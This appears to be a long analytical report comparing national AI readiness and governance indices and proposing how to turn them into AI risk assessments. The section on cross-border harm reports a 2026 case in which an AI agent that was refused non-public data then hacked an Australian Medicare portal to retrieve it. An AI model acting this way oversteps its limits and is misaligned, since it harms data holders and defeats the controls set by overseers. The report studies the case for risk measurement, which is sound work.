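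The separate figures are also more useful for assessing risk. Europeans use generative AI about as much as Americans do, so they are probably about as exposed to its failures. But because the EU has so few of the chips, it has much less direct control over where the largest models come from and depends more on what its regulators can require of foreign companies.

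## How far the indices agree and how stable they are

A country can rank near the top of one AI index and in the middle of another, because publishers choose different indicators and combine them differently. *Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025) examines how far seven indices agree: the Oxford Insights, IMF, Tortoise, Stanford and AGILE indices, the Global Index on Responsible AI, and the OECD's Going Digital Toolkit. The toolkit covers digital technology in general and is separate from the OECD's newer AI index.

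### How closely the scores match

For each pair of indices, Levy Yeyati correlated the scores of the countries that both cover. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores rise together in an exact straight line, 0 means they have no straight-line relationship, and −1 means one falls in an exact straight line as the other rises.

| Pair of indices | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Oxford Insights and IMF | 0.93 |
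| Tortoise and Stanford | 0.88 |
| AGILE and IMF | 0.72 |
| AGILE and Oxford Insights | 0.50 |
| IMF and Stanford | 0.32 |
| Tortoise and Going Digital | 0.05 |
| Global Index on Responsible AI and Stanford | −0.44 |

The average agreement between pairs of indices depends on which pairs are included. It is 0.47 for five of the indices and 0.33 for all seven. The first five form ten pairs, and the AGILE Index and the Global Index on Responsible AI add 11 more, which must average only about 0.20 to bring the overall figure down to 0.33. The overall average therefore understates how closely the first five agree.

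Puerta Pereira separates indices of AI supply, such as Stanford's, from indices of demand, such as those from Oxford Insights and the IMF. Tortoise's index, which covers who builds and sells AI, belongs with Stanford's. Correlations are high within each group and low between them. For example, the correlation between the IMF and Stanford indices is 0.32.

### Why agreement can mislead

Two indices can be highly correlated without agreeing about most countries, because one country far ahead in both can raise the correlation. Suppose 35 countries have unrelated scores in the two indices, typically 5 points from the average, and a 36th country is 55 points ahead in both. The correlation would be 0.77. The United States is about that far ahead of most countries in Stanford's index and also far ahead in Tortoise's, so much of the 0.88 correlation between them may come from one country. Correlating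 ranks instead of scores would avoid this problem.

Correlations also depend on the mix of countries. They tend to be weaker among similar countries, just as height and weight correlate less strongly among adults than among people of all ages. The correlation between the Oxford Insights and IMF indices covers well over 100 countries, from the richest to the poorest, while any comparison with Stanford's covers at most 36, most of them rich. Levy Yeyati warns in an appendix that correlations from samples of different sizes are not directly comparable.

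Indices may also agree because they use the same data. If two indices each average two indicators and share one of them, their correlation is 0.5 when all three indicators are unrelated and have the same spread. Stanford and Tortoise have both used the Top500 list of supercomputers. Oxford Insights has used the World Bank's governance indicators, and the IMF's index also rates government effectiveness. The agreement between Oxford Insights and the IMF is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent assessments would be.

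National wealth is another possible cause, since rich countries tend to have better internet access, schools and courts. Levy Yeyati tested this by regressing each index on the logarithm of income per person and on whether a country is in Latin America or the Caribbean. Together, these two variables explain 43% of the variation in the IMF's scores (R² = 0.43), 39% for Oxford Insights, 18% for Tortoise and 3% for Stanford. Countries with twice the income score about 5 points higher out of 100 on the Oxford Insights and IMF indices, but only 1 point higher on Stanford's, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

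On these figures, wealth is not the main reason the Oxford Insights and IMF scores match. Even if income and region affected both indices in the same way, removing their influence would lower the correlation only from 0.93 to about 0.88. However, an R² of 0.43 is surprisingly low for an index built partly on internet access and schooling, and data problems in the study could have weakened the measured link with income and region.

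### Problems in the data

Some of the study's samples are larger than the number of countries that exist. For a comparison of Latin America with the rest of the world, Levy Yeyati reports 58 Latin American and Caribbean countries in the Oxford Insights index and 306 elsewhere. The region has only 33 independent countries, and the index covers 183 in total according to the same study. The other samples are also too large:

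| Index | Countries covered, according to the study | Reported sample |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Insights | 183 | 364 |
| IMF | 174 or 191 | 308 |
| Global Index on Responsible AI | 138 | 274 |
| Tortoise | 83 | 117 |
| Going Digital | 44 | 88 |
| AGILE | 40 | 78 |

Most countries therefore probably appear twice. A note on the Going Digital sample mentions "some repeated entries for robustness", but repeating a country adds no information.

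If every country appears exactly twice, averages, correlations and R² stay the same, but p-values come out too low because each copy is counted as new evidence. If the regressions used the doubled data, correcting for this would raise the p-values for Latin America's lower scores from 0.012 to about 0.08 on the IMF index and from 0.024 to about 0.11 on the AGILE Index, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The link between income and the Oxford Insights and IMF scores would remain statistically significant.

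The −0.44 correlation between the Global Index on Responsible AI and Stanford's index is also doubtful. The United States is far ahead on Stanford's index and fifth on the other, which should pull the correlation upwards. For the five countries whose scores Levy Yeyati lists, the correlation is +0.21. The appendix also reports two correlations between parts of the indices, and both are positive (0.37 and 0.28). A negative correlation is still possible, but the −0.44 needs to be reproduced before anyone relies on it.

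The Global Index on Responsible AI seems to agree well with the other measures of government. Levy Yeyati's appendix gives correlations of 0.79 between its governance scores and those of Oxford Insights, and 0.78 with the IMF's, although Levy Yeyati also describes the index as weakly correlated "across the board".

Latin America's average is below the rest of the world's on all six indices compared, so the direction of the gap is sound. But Levy Yeyati thinks the AGILE Index presents the region more favourably than the others do, although it shows the widest gap, with averages of 58 points for Latin America and 77 for the rest of the world.

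### Rank gaps and the length of the list

Levy Yeyati also calculated the gap between each country's best and worst rank. India has the largest gap of the five countries in the table, at 61 places.

| Index (entries ranked) | United States | United Kingdom | China | Estonia | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tortoise (83) | 1 | 4 | 2 | 32 | 10 |
| Stanford (36) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 32 | 4 |
| Oxford Insights (183) | 1 | 5 | 23 | 21 | 45 |
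| IMF (191) | 3 | 12 | 29 | 5 | 65 |
| Going Digital (44) | 5 | 15 | 11 | 2 | 25 |
| AGILE (40) | 2 | 5 | 1 | Not covered | 34 |
| Global Index on Responsible AI (138) | 5 | 4 | 32 | 6 | 25 |
| Gap between best and worst | 4 | 12 | 31 | 30 | 61 |

The gaps between a country's ranks depend heavily on how many countries each index covers. India's lowest rank is 65th, on the IMF's index, which is in the top 35% of that list. Its rank of 34th out of 40 on the AGILE Index is much worse relative to the length of the list. Stanford's list has fewer than 65 countries.

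Converting ranks to relative positions within each list does not make the indices fully comparable. Estonia ranks 32nd on both Tortoise's and Stanford's indices, which puts it in the top 40% of Tortoise's list but near the bottom of Stanford's. Stanford mostly covers countries with a lot of AI activity, so a low position on its list does not imply a low position worldwide.

It is fairer to compare the indices by how they rank the same countries against each other. Among the five in the table, India is always fourth or fifth, so the 61-place gap mostly reflects the length of the lists. But Estonia is first of the five on Going Digital and last on Tortoise's and Stanford's indices, and China is ahead of the other three on the AGILE Index and last on the Global Index on Responsible AI. The indices do disagree about Estonia and China, but the United States is in the top five of every index.

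### When disagreement is correct

An index of AI development should rank China far above Estonia, while an index of responsible government should rank it far below. China has a huge AI industry but scores poorly on human rights, and Estonia has excellent digital public services but a small AI industry. If the two indices agreed, at least one would be measuring the wrong thing. Their disagreement is useful for assessing risk because it separates a country's capacity to develop AI from its capacity to oversee it.

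Levy Yeyati attributes much of the divergence to definitions, in particular the difference between readiness to adopt AI and preparedness to adapt to its effects. But the two indices that match most closely in the study are one of readiness (Oxford Insights) and one of preparedness (IMF), so the indicators an index uses matter more than its label.

Pillars with similar labels can also measure different things. The infrastructure scores of Oxford Insights and the IMF correlate at 0.92, but Stanford's infrastructure scores correlate at only 0.18 with Oxford Insights' digital capacity scores. Stanford's pillar mostly covers supercomputers and semiconductor exports, which are poor indicators of how well a government's digital systems work. Research and innovation scores have an average correlation of 0.58 across six indices, which is moderate for measures meant to cover the same subject.

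The governance scores split into two groups. Tortoise's government strategy score correlates at 0.73 with the AGILE pillar on strategies, laws and international participation. The Oxford Insights and IMF scores, which rely more on the general quality of government, correlate at 0.85. But Oxford Insights' governance score correlates at only 0.15 with the AGILE pillar. A country with many AI policies does not necessarily have a capable government, and an oversight measure should cover both.

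AGILE's governance environment pillar seems to measure something different from the other governance scores. It correlates negatively with seven of the eight others, including −0.40 with government action on responsible AI. This is probably because countries score higher on it when they have fewer recorded AI incidents, and the governments most active on AI tend to be in countries where people use AI more and report more problems.

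### Different rankings for the same year

A single publisher's rankings can change even when the countries have not. Stanford has published at least three rankings for 2023. In the first, from 2024, Stanford HAI ranked the United Kingdom third, the United Arab Emirates fourth and India fifth. In November 2024, Parli and colleagues swapped India and the United Arab Emirates, and Japan replaced Belgium in the top ten.

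Both 2024 versions cover the same 36 countries and use the same 42 indicators, so the weights are the most likely cause of the differences in scores. The weights described in the first version are based on how relevant the team thought each indicator was. The November weights also reflect data coverage, which lowered the weight of education. The United Kingdom has the most AI degree programmes taught in English, and its score fell from 31.89 to 27.21.

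The 2025 release appears to have changed the 2023 ranking again. Outlook Business reports that the United Kingdom rose from sixth place in 2023 to fifth in 2024, and India from seventh to third. Stanford's paper had ranked the United Kingdom third and India fourth for 2023, so both accounts can be right only if Stanford recalculated that year. AI Spectrum India's *India Ranks Third in Global AI Vibrancy Index* dates India's seventh place to 2024, but India was fourth in the ranking that Stanford published in 2024, so this looks like a mix-up.

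The 2025 release uses fewer indicators and groups them into different pillars. Fattorini and colleagues also mention changes to the indicators' coverage, and Stanford changed its source of publication data in 2025. Any of these changes could have moved the United Kingdom and India in the ranking. To separate their effects, Stanford could run the old method on the new data and the new method on the old data, and publish both results.

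Comparing ranks from different editions can reverse a trend. The United Kingdom appears to have fallen from third to fifth between the 2024 paper and the 2025 release, but within the 2025 release it rose from sixth to fifth. India rose one place by the first comparison and four by the second. The comparison within one release is better because it uses the same method for both years.

Other indices have similar problems:

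- China overtook the United States on the 2025 AGILE Index by 70.1 points to 69.9. A tiny change in one indicator could reverse that order.
- On the Global Index on Responsible AI, the United States fell from 72.8 points in the first edition to 53.3 in the second, while China rose from 35.3 to 43.6. The second edition introduced a deduction for AI systems with unacceptable risks, so part of the change could come from the method.
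- Ranks can move even within one edition, as they did when Oxford Insights corrected its 2025 scores.

### Countries that are missing

Parli and colleagues list Brazil and Mexico among the 36 countries in Stanford's 2024 tool, so Levy Yeyati is wrong to claim that it leaves out Latin America completely. Stanford included Mexico despite thin data. The tool's coverage of the region is still poor, with no Argentina, Chile or Colombia, and South Africa is the only African country on the list. Tortoise covered seven Latin American countries in 2024, and Puerta Pereira describes a regional index that covers 19 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean.

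An index's choice of countries can make findings look more important than they are. Voronoi, a website for data graphics, reports that India is the only lower-middle-income country in the top 30 of Stanford's tool. But India was the only lower-middle-income country the tool covered at all in 2024. If the list hasn't changed, we can't infer from this finding how Indonesia, Nigeria or Vietnam would rank, because Stanford did not assess them.

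An index may score fewer countries than its headline number suggests. WITSA launched its index as covering 128 economies, but it scores only 105 and "tracks" the other 23. Only 115 countries appear in all three of the broadest indices in Levy Yeyati's study (Oxford Insights, the IMF and the Global Index on Responsible AI).

### Reporting a range of ranks

Publishers could show how much a ranking depends on their choices. *Uncertainty analysis* measures how much each country's rank varies when the choices change, and *sensitivity analysis* works out which choices cause the variation. The usual procedure has four steps:

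1. List the choices that a reasonable person could dispute, such as weights, normalisation and how to fill gaps, and set plausible options for each.
2. Pick one combination of options at random and calculate the ranking.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Report each country's median rank and the range that contains, say, 90% of its ranks.

Of the three invented countries from the previous section, A has the most chips, B the most papers and C the best governance. Suppose the publisher tries three sets of weights, three ways of scaling the chips (linear, logarithmic and capped at 300,000) and two values for C's chip count (the true figure and the median of A and B). That makes 18 combinations.

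| Weights | Order with C's true chip count | Order with C's chips estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | A, B, C | A, C, B |
| Governance counts for half | A, C, B | C, A, B |
| Chips count for half | A, B, C | A, C, B |

In each case, the ranking is the same under all three ways of scaling the chips. Estimating C's chips changes the ranking in every row, and changing the weights changes it in both columns. A ranks first or second, B second or third, and C anywhere from first to third. Finding out how many chips C has would therefore help the publisher more than deciding whether to use a logarithmic scale.

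Few publishers of AI indices seem to give a range of ranks for each country. Parli and colleagues cite a review of composite indices which found that researchers have paid less attention to testing robustness than to building the indices. They leave even a test of missing data to a possible future version of their own paper. They also promise three- or five-year averages to reduce the effect of unusual years. Fierce Network reports that the United States moves between third and eleventh place under different weights, but it does not give a range for every country.

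Stanford's tool has long let users test how the choice of weights affects the results. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes three weighting options, and the current tool has a slider for every weight. But users see results for only one set of weights at a time and are unlikely to try thousands. They also can't use the sliders to change the normalisation or the treatment of missing data.

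### Alternatives to a single ranking

Stanford HAI at first let readers set their own parameters in its tool instead of ranking countries, calling single rankings "notoriously tricky." By 2024 the tool had a default ranking. Publishers can avoid false precision in several other ways.

Index publishers could sort countries into tiers. Parli and colleagues identify three for 2017–2023. The United States and China are at the top, the United Kingdom and India form a stable middle tier, and countries such as France, Germany and Japan often change places in the lower tier. But the 2025 release put the United Kingdom and India sixth and seventh for 2023, which breaks up the middle tier. Only the top tier has survived every version. Tiers work when large gaps separate groups of countries. Otherwise, the publisher has to draw a line between countries that are almost the same.

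A profile with separate scores for different subjects keeps more information than a single overall score. Stanford's tool has three sub-indices. Belgium came third on the one for policy, governance and public engagement, with 55.92 points, but was not in the overall top ten in November 2024. On the innovation sub-index, China scored 53.08, far behind the United States' 79.20 but more than three times the score of Japan, which came fourth. For assessing risk, the simplest useful profile would have one score for development capacity and another for oversight capacity, each with a range.

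One of the two tools Levy Yeyati proposes is a dashboard with six pillars: governance, innovation, infrastructure, skills, inclusion and adoption. It would take components from existing indices. Where two components measure the same thing, it would keep one and use the other as a check. This would reduce double-counting, but the dashboard would still have any errors and gaps in country coverage found in the source indices. It can also produce a single composite score, which brings back the problem of choosing weights.

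Levy Yeyati's other proposal, the Adaptive AI Readiness Index, would measure how far each country is from its own targets instead of ranking countries. Every country would report on basics such as electricity, digital skills and the quality of its institutions, and on its ability to learn and to handle crises. Each would then choose modules for innovation, economic transformation, social resilience or development, depending on its goals. Governments, companies and citizens' groups would agree on the weights. He suggests a 12-month pilot in Latin America with regional development banks.

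This modular approach could work well for a government planning its own AI policy. It is much less suitable for comparing risk between countries, because a government could leave out the modules it does badly on. None of the four modules is about supervising companies that build advanced AI. The closest suggested indicator is how often independent auditors check high-risk AI systems, and a country that didn't choose to work on inclusive AI would not have to report it.

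## From capacity scores to an assessment of risk

The European Commission and humanitarian agencies launched the INFORM Risk Index in 2014. It rates 191 countries from 0 to 10 on their risk of a humanitarian crisis, with higher scores meaning greater risk. Its method suggests what the AI indices would have to add to measure risk instead of capacity.

### How a disaster risk index works

INFORM gives each country three scores. "Hazard and exposure" covers how likely events such as floods and conflicts are to reach people. The developers treat this as one score because a cyclone over an empty ocean puts nobody at risk. "Vulnerability" covers poverty and groups that need extra help, and "lack of coping capacity" covers weak institutions and infrastructure. The total is their geometric average:

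risk = (hazard and exposure × vulnerability × lack of coping capacity)^(1/3)

If any of the three factors is zero, the risk is zero, so in theory even the strongest cyclone poses no risk to a country that copes perfectly.

The United States is in the "high" class for hazard and exposure but scores only 3.2 overall, because its people are not very vulnerable and it copes well. Malawi scores 4.4 despite low hazard and exposure, because its people are vulnerable and it copes poorly.

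At the lower levels of the index, INFORM combines indicators so that a severe problem counts for more than a mild one. An ordinary geometric average gives more weight to low scores, so INFORM reverses the scores before averaging them and then reverses the result. Suppose a country scores 9 for floods and 1 for earthquakes. The ordinary geometric average is √(9 × 1) = 3. Subtracting each score from 10 gives 1 and 9, whose geometric average is also 3, and subtracting that from 10 gives 7. INFORM also adds a constant to avoid zeros, which changes the result a little. An AI index could use the same method so that a low risk of fraud doesn't hide a high risk of biological attacks.

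Lagüera González and Smallenbroek (2024), in *JRC Statistical Audit of the INFORM Risk index*, recalculated the index 5,000 times with different weights, averaging formulas and ways of filling gaps. Only 17 of the 191 countries were most often placed in a different risk class, out of five, than in the original index. They also found that many of the natural hazard indicators have little or no correlation with the total score. This is probably because poor countries tend to have both vulnerable populations and weak institutions, so two of the three component scores move together and dominate the total. An AI risk index with the same structure could mostly measure poverty, with chips and models making little difference.

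### Where the AI indicators fit

Some AI indicators fit each part of the formula, but the most important data are missing.

| Part | What existing indicators cover | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Training compute, installed compute, number of large models | What the models can do that is dangerous, and how well developers control them |
| Exposure | Share of people and companies that use AI, internet access | AI in hospitals, banks and power grids, and which foreign models they rely on |
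| Vulnerability | Education, digital skills, social protection | How fast organisations fix software flaws, how easily a cloned voice fools people |
| Lack of coping capacity | Missing laws, strategies and safety institutes | Legal power over developers, models tested, time taken to respond |

The exposure data measure how common AI use is, but not how much depends on it. In the European Union, more than 40% of companies in information and communication used AI in 2025, according to Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*. That figure counts a company that uses AI to draft emails the same as one that lets an AI agent change its live database, although a fault would do far more damage at the second.

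The hazard data are weaker still. INFORM includes the number of people in each country expected to be exposed to river floods in an average year. The equivalent for voice-cloning fraud would be the number of people who get a call from a cloned voice each year. No AI index has that figure, so compute has to serve as a proxy, which is like using the length of a country's rivers to measure flood exposure.

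AI also differs from natural disasters such as earthquakes in that governments can reduce the hazard itself, for example by stopping a company from releasing a model until the company fixes it. Oversight therefore affects both hazard and coping capacity, and the designers of an index should decide where to count it.

### The three countries again

The invented countries from earlier show how much the choice of hazard indicator matters. A has the most chips, B the most papers and C the best governance. Reversing their governance scores gives A 60, B 100 and C 0 for lack of oversight. The example has no vulnerability data, but leaving vulnerability out doesn't change the countries' order if all three are equally vulnerable. The risk score is then the square root of the product of hazard and lack of oversight.

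| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip score | 100 | 14.1 | 0 |
| Paper score | 62.5 | 100 | 0 |
| Lack of oversight | 60 | 100 | 0 |
| Risk if hazard is chips alone | 77.5 | 37.6 | 0 |
| Risk if hazard is chips on a logarithmic scale | 77.5 | 76.7 | 0 |
| Risk if hazard is the average of chips and papers | 69.8 | 75.5 | 0 |

With the same data for each country, the comparison between A and B depends on how hazard is scored. If hazard is measured by chips alone, A's risk is twice B's. On a logarithmic scale, their risks are almost equal. If papers count for half of the hazard score, B has the highest risk, and it passes A once papers count for more than about 42%.

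C's zero is also misleading, because it comes from min-max normalisation and C's real risk is low but not zero. A zero in INFORM is meant to represent a real absence of risk. An AI index that multiplies scores should also set its zero at a real value, such as no AI chips or a regulator that has tested every large model.

The right hazard indicator depends on the harm. Compute is more relevant to the risk of a dangerous new model. Skilled people matter more to the risk of criminals adapting an existing model, though many of B's papers could be about medical imaging. A publisher should choose the harm first, then the indicator, and also publish the results of the alternatives, because otherwise it is too easy to pick the version that gives a plausible ranking.

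### Four ways to present the result

The combined score above is simple, and it is highest for countries with both a large hazard and weak oversight. But a country with 90 for hazard and 10 for lack of oversight scores 30, and so does one with 10 for hazard and 90 for lack of oversight. The first mainly has to maintain its good oversight, while the second needs to build a regulator, perhaps before its AI industry grows.

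**The gap between development and governance.** Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2024* that governance should match development, because too little governance lets AI harm society and too much stifles innovation. Subtracting the governance score from the development score would measure the mismatch. If chips are the only measure of development, the gap is 60 for A, 14.1 for B and −100 for C.

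A gap of zero between a country's development and governance scores doesn't mean its governance is good enough. A country with 90 for both has the same gap as one with 10 for both, yet a failure in the first could do much more damage. The scores also only compare countries with each other, so the best-prepared government gets 100 even if every government is unprepared. In the 2025 edition, high-income countries average 48 for development and 58 for governance instruments, and the poorer countries average 24 and 38. Subtracting one score from the other makes the poorer group look slightly better governed for its level of development, but it doesn't show that the group is safer.

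A chart with development on one axis and oversight on the other keeps both numbers. A is at 100 for development and 40 for oversight, B is at 14 and 0, and C is at 0 and 100. Readers can see that A and B both need better oversight and that A's case is more urgent. Uncertain figures, such as China's compute, can appear as boxes instead of points. But people tend to divide such charts into quadrants, and one revised estimate can then move a country near a line into a different category.

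Qiao and colleagues use a similar chart to plot risks instead of countries, with urgency on one axis and potential consequences on the other. Each corner has a response. Urgent but local harms call for quick containment, while urgent harms that could be widespread and irreversible call for testing before release. They set no numerical thresholds, which avoids false precision, but two analysts could put the same risk in different corners.

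**Minimum requirements.** A publisher could set minimum requirements for each country and report which ones it doesn't meet. Suppose every country needs a governance rating of at least 50, and a country with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents needs 70. A is above that compute threshold, so it fails with 60. B fails with 40, and C passes with 90. B can't make up for its low rating by publishing more papers. Qiao and colleagues find that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they assessed have fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. At most seven of those countries would therefore meet a requirement to have such arrangements, so that requirement alone would tell users a lot.

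Someone has to decide where to set the minimum requirements, and governments can meet a formal requirement without doing much. Even so, combining minimum requirements with a two-axis chart is probably the most useful design for a government, because the chart shows how much oversight a country needs and the requirements show what to do next.

### Proposals for AI risk indices

A few people have proposed indices specifically for AI risk, but none has produced a working country ranking. An online forum post from around New Year 2026 suggested an "Alignment Preparedness Index" and a "Proliferation Risk Index". The first would track how a country's computing power and safety laws change relative to each other. The second would map the spread of hardware that can train the most advanced models without safety oversight. The post presented these ideas as early and rough, with no formulas, weights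 or country scores. They drew on a dataset combining public data from Stanford, the Global Index on Responsible AI and the OECD.

The Alignment Preparedness Index is a version of the gap design, with an extra problem. If a country's compute doubles every year and its parliament passes one safety law in three years, its compute will be eight times as large, so the gap will grow almost regardless of whether the law is any good. The Proliferation Risk Index has a better basis, because governments can influence both hardware and oversight. But it would miss the hardware that people use to run models, which matters more for fraud.

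The most developed proposal, *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025), measures a country's vulnerability, its coping capacity, and its "adaptive capacity", meaning policies that reduce risk in the longer term. It leaves out the hazard, and Gandhi and colleagues expect tests of the models themselves to measure that. The framework also separates cyberattacks from chemical and biological attacks, so medical stockpiles don't count towards protection against hacking.

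They tried it on Australia with public data, as an exploratory exercise without a total score. Their main difficulty was having no standard for judging whether Australia's results were adequate. A health security index with detailed data helped with biological risks, but they found nothing similar for cybersecurity. They concluded, among other things, that the Australian government could follow good cybersecurity practice more closely. The next year, an AI agent broke into an Australian government portal. That mildly supports the method, though the same advice would suit almost any government.

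General risk indices contain little about AI. The Global Governance Forum's *Global Catastrophic Risk Index* scores 163 countries on 109 indicators, and its 2025/2026 edition mentions AI mainly as something that could worsen unemployment, inequality and the spread of autonomous weapons. It rates Norway, Denmark, Sweden, Switzerland and Iceland as the countries least at risk. This ranking is a reasonable guide to which countries would cope well with a disaster, but it doesn't show where an AI-related disaster might start.

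### Companies differ within a country

One objection to any national score is that developers in the same country can behave very differently. Suppose one company tests all its models before release and another tests none. If they release the same number of models, the national testing rate is 50%, which describes neither company.

An index can deal with some of this by scoring a country on its weakest large developer instead of the average, since one careless company can cause an accident. For oversight, the country is still the right unit, because governments make laws that apply to every company on their territory. But differences inside a company are harder to capture. OpenAI's public models usually have safeguards that the agent in the Australian case lacked, so a good score for the company's products would have been weak evidence that the agent was safe.

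### Harm crosses borders

The Australian case is also the clearest example of harm that a national score would miss. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then hacked into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

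The delay had three parts:

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Until OpenAI's security team had documented the breach | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| Until OpenAI told the Australian government | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| Until the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity and AI safety bodies knew | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI sent its warning at 2.42 am to an inbox for tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, found it in a daily check almost 36 hours later and took until 15 September to confirm the flaw. Most of the 92 days passed before any Australian official could have acted. A faster Australian response could have saved about a week.

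A score for the risk created by Australian AI would have missed the breach because the agent was American, and a score for American AI would include the agent but not the people whose data it could reach. Separate scores for the risk a country creates and the risk it bears could address this. The second score would need data on which foreign models people and agencies in each country use, much as trade statistics list imports by origin. Even that data would not have covered the Medicare portal, since the agency wasn't using the agent that attacked it.

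The case also shows why a measure of coping capacity should include the law. In November 2026 the government announced an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly", according to Information Age. When a journalist asked whether OpenAI had avoided criminal charges because it had not technically broken the law, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not answer directly. An index could record whether a country's reporting rules apply to foreign developers and whether its courts can enforce them.

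### Open-weight models need no national compute

Anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model, even in a country that has never trained a large one, and the developer's government can't take it back. A country's own compute is therefore a poor indicator of the hazard its people face.

If everyone can download the same model, the hazard is about the same everywhere. A common hazard raises all scores by the same proportion in the INFORM formula, so the ranking depends only on exposure, vulnerability and coping capacity. Suppose two countries both score 80 for hazard and exposure. Country A scores 20 for vulnerability and 30 for lack of coping capacity, which gives a risk score of about 36. Country B scores 60 and 50, which gives about 62. Changing the shared 80 cannot reverse their order. An index of the risk people bear from open-weight models therefore does not need compute data,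 which are poor.

National figures still matter for the country where the developer is based. Its government has the last chance to require tests before release, so an index of the risk a country creates should count large open-weight models separately from models that the developer can still change or switch off. In other countries, protection depends on potential victims' defences. Gandhi and colleagues cite research arguing that controls on AI systems will become less effective as training costs fall and more developers release powerful systems without safeguards.

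### High capacity can raise both hazard and response

Engineers and chips can help a country build a dangerous model or defend itself against one, so it is unclear whether more capacity should raise or lower a risk score. Suppose a country scores 50 for hazard and 50 for lack of coping capacity, and growth in its AI industry raises hazard to 70. If the government uses the new expertise well enough to cut lack of coping capacity to 36, the risk score stays at 50. If the expertise stays in the companies, the risk score rises to 59.

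A risk assessment should classify resources by who controls them. A company's chips belong under hazard, and a regulator's testing team belongs under coping capacity. Spare private-sector capacity should count towards coping only if the government has a way to use it, such as an agreement to call on company engineers in an emergency.

Australia's experience shows that general capacity isn't enough. The defence minister, Richard Marles, told reporters that the country's cybersecurity agencies were among the best in the world. That may be true, but they couldn't help until someone had read the email.

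### What could validate a risk score

The audit of INFORM shows that its scores are stable, but a stable score can still be wrong. A stronger test is whether countries with high scores later suffer more harm. For AI, a publisher could calculate scores for 2026 and compare them with what happens in 2027. Each meaning of country-level risk would need its own outcome:

- For the risk a country creates, the number and severity of incidents anywhere in the world that involve models built there.
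- For the risk its people bear, losses per person, such as money lost to voice-cloning fraud.
- For the risk of a failed response, how many days the government takes to learn of an incident and contain it.

Most of these data don't exist, so researchers turn to databases of AI incidents. The OECD runs one of the largest, which automatically collects news reports and groups them into incidents and "hazards", meaning events that could have led to harm. OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann said in February 2026 that the monthly average had risen from 92 in 2022 to 324 in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact* (2026).

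Qiao and colleagues took figures from the same database eight months later and found about 4,600 records for 2025, or about 383 a month. This is 18% more than Cormann's figure for the same year, possibly because the OECD added records or changed how it groups them. Qiao and colleagues also found more than 4,600 records for the first eight months of 2026, or at least 575 a month. They warn that this growth is not the same as growth in actual incidents, because media coverage and collection methods affect the totals.

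Other counts disagree much more. The 2024 edition of the AGILE Index reports a 12-fold increase in AI incidents in 2023, and Zeng and colleagues report that they roughly doubled in 2024, which would be about a 24-fold rise in two years. The OECD's figures imply that records rose only about 2.4-fold, from about 1,100 in 2022 to 2,700 in 2024. The two counts may use different records, but with a tenfold difference in growth, the trend in one database is not a sound test of a risk score.

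Comparisons between countries are even harder because reporting varies. Suppose country X has 1,000 incidents in a year and journalists report 30% of them, while country Y has 4,000 and journalists report 5%. The database would then contain 300 incidents for X and 200 for Y. A good risk index would rank Y as riskier, but it would wrongly appear inaccurate when checked against the database. Countries with a free press, many English-language news sites and active regulators will tend to look dangerous in such data.

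Timing causes errors too. The figures that Qiao and colleagues use end on 31 August 2026, when the Medicare breach was more than ten weeks old but the government had not heard about it. The breach could hardly have appeared in a count of news reports by then, and many others may never appear.

Researchers can reduce these biases by counting only serious incidents, such as deaths or large financial losses, which are harder to miss. They can also estimate each country's reporting rate by checking what share of the incidents known from court records or bank data also appeared in the news. The OECD has developed a common framework for reporting incidents, which should eventually make national records easier to compare. At first, though, countries that adopt it will probably appear to have more incidents than those that don't.

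Incident databases cannot test a score for harms that have not happened yet, such as losing control of a highly autonomous system. Qiao and colleagues note that the evidence on catastrophic risks comes mainly from expert judgement and tests of models. A low incident count therefore does not show that these risks are low in the countries where the most powerful models are built.

Response times are easier to test. With governments' agreement, a publisher could send a realistic but harmless incident report to the public contact point in each country, without announcing the date, and record how long it takes to reach someone with the authority to act. Australia's result in September 2026 was nine days. Without results from other countries, we can't tell whether that is slow.

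## How governments respond to being ranked

Governments react to their scores, so an index can change the countries it measures. Suppose journalists report that a country ranks 60th in AI. Ministers worry about how this looks to voters and investors, and promise to reach the top 40 within three years. Officials then look for the indicators they can improve most quickly and cheaply. The country's rank rises, even if its ability to build or oversee AI has barely changed. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people make it a target.

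### Cheap and expensive indicators

In Stanford's 2024 tool, adopting a national AI strategy was worth more points than producing the most notable models, although it is far easier.

| Indicator | What a government can do to raise it | What may stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| National AI strategy | Publish a document | Budgets, laws and staff |
| AI ministry or safety institute | Create a body or rename an old one | Legal power over companies |
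| Number of AI laws | Pass several narrow laws instead of a broad one | Enforcement |
| Patent filings | Subsidise applications | Quality of the inventions |
| Installed compute | Buy chips, obtain export licences and supply electricity | Very little, if only working chips count |
| Evaluators who can test models | Train people for years or outbid AI companies | Very little, if the definition is strict |

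Raising a country's compute score is expensive only if the ranking's publisher checks that the chips exist. The TRG ranking almost certainly counted planned clusters, so a government could have raised its score by announcing a data centre, which costs much less than building one.

### Rank targets in AI policy

In Tortoise's first Global AI Index, Malta ranked 32nd of 54 countries overall and 36th for research, but tenth for government strategy. According to the Malta Digital Innovation Authority, the junior minister Silvio Schembri said that Malta had reached its target of a top-ten place for its AI strategy within a few months of launching the strategy.

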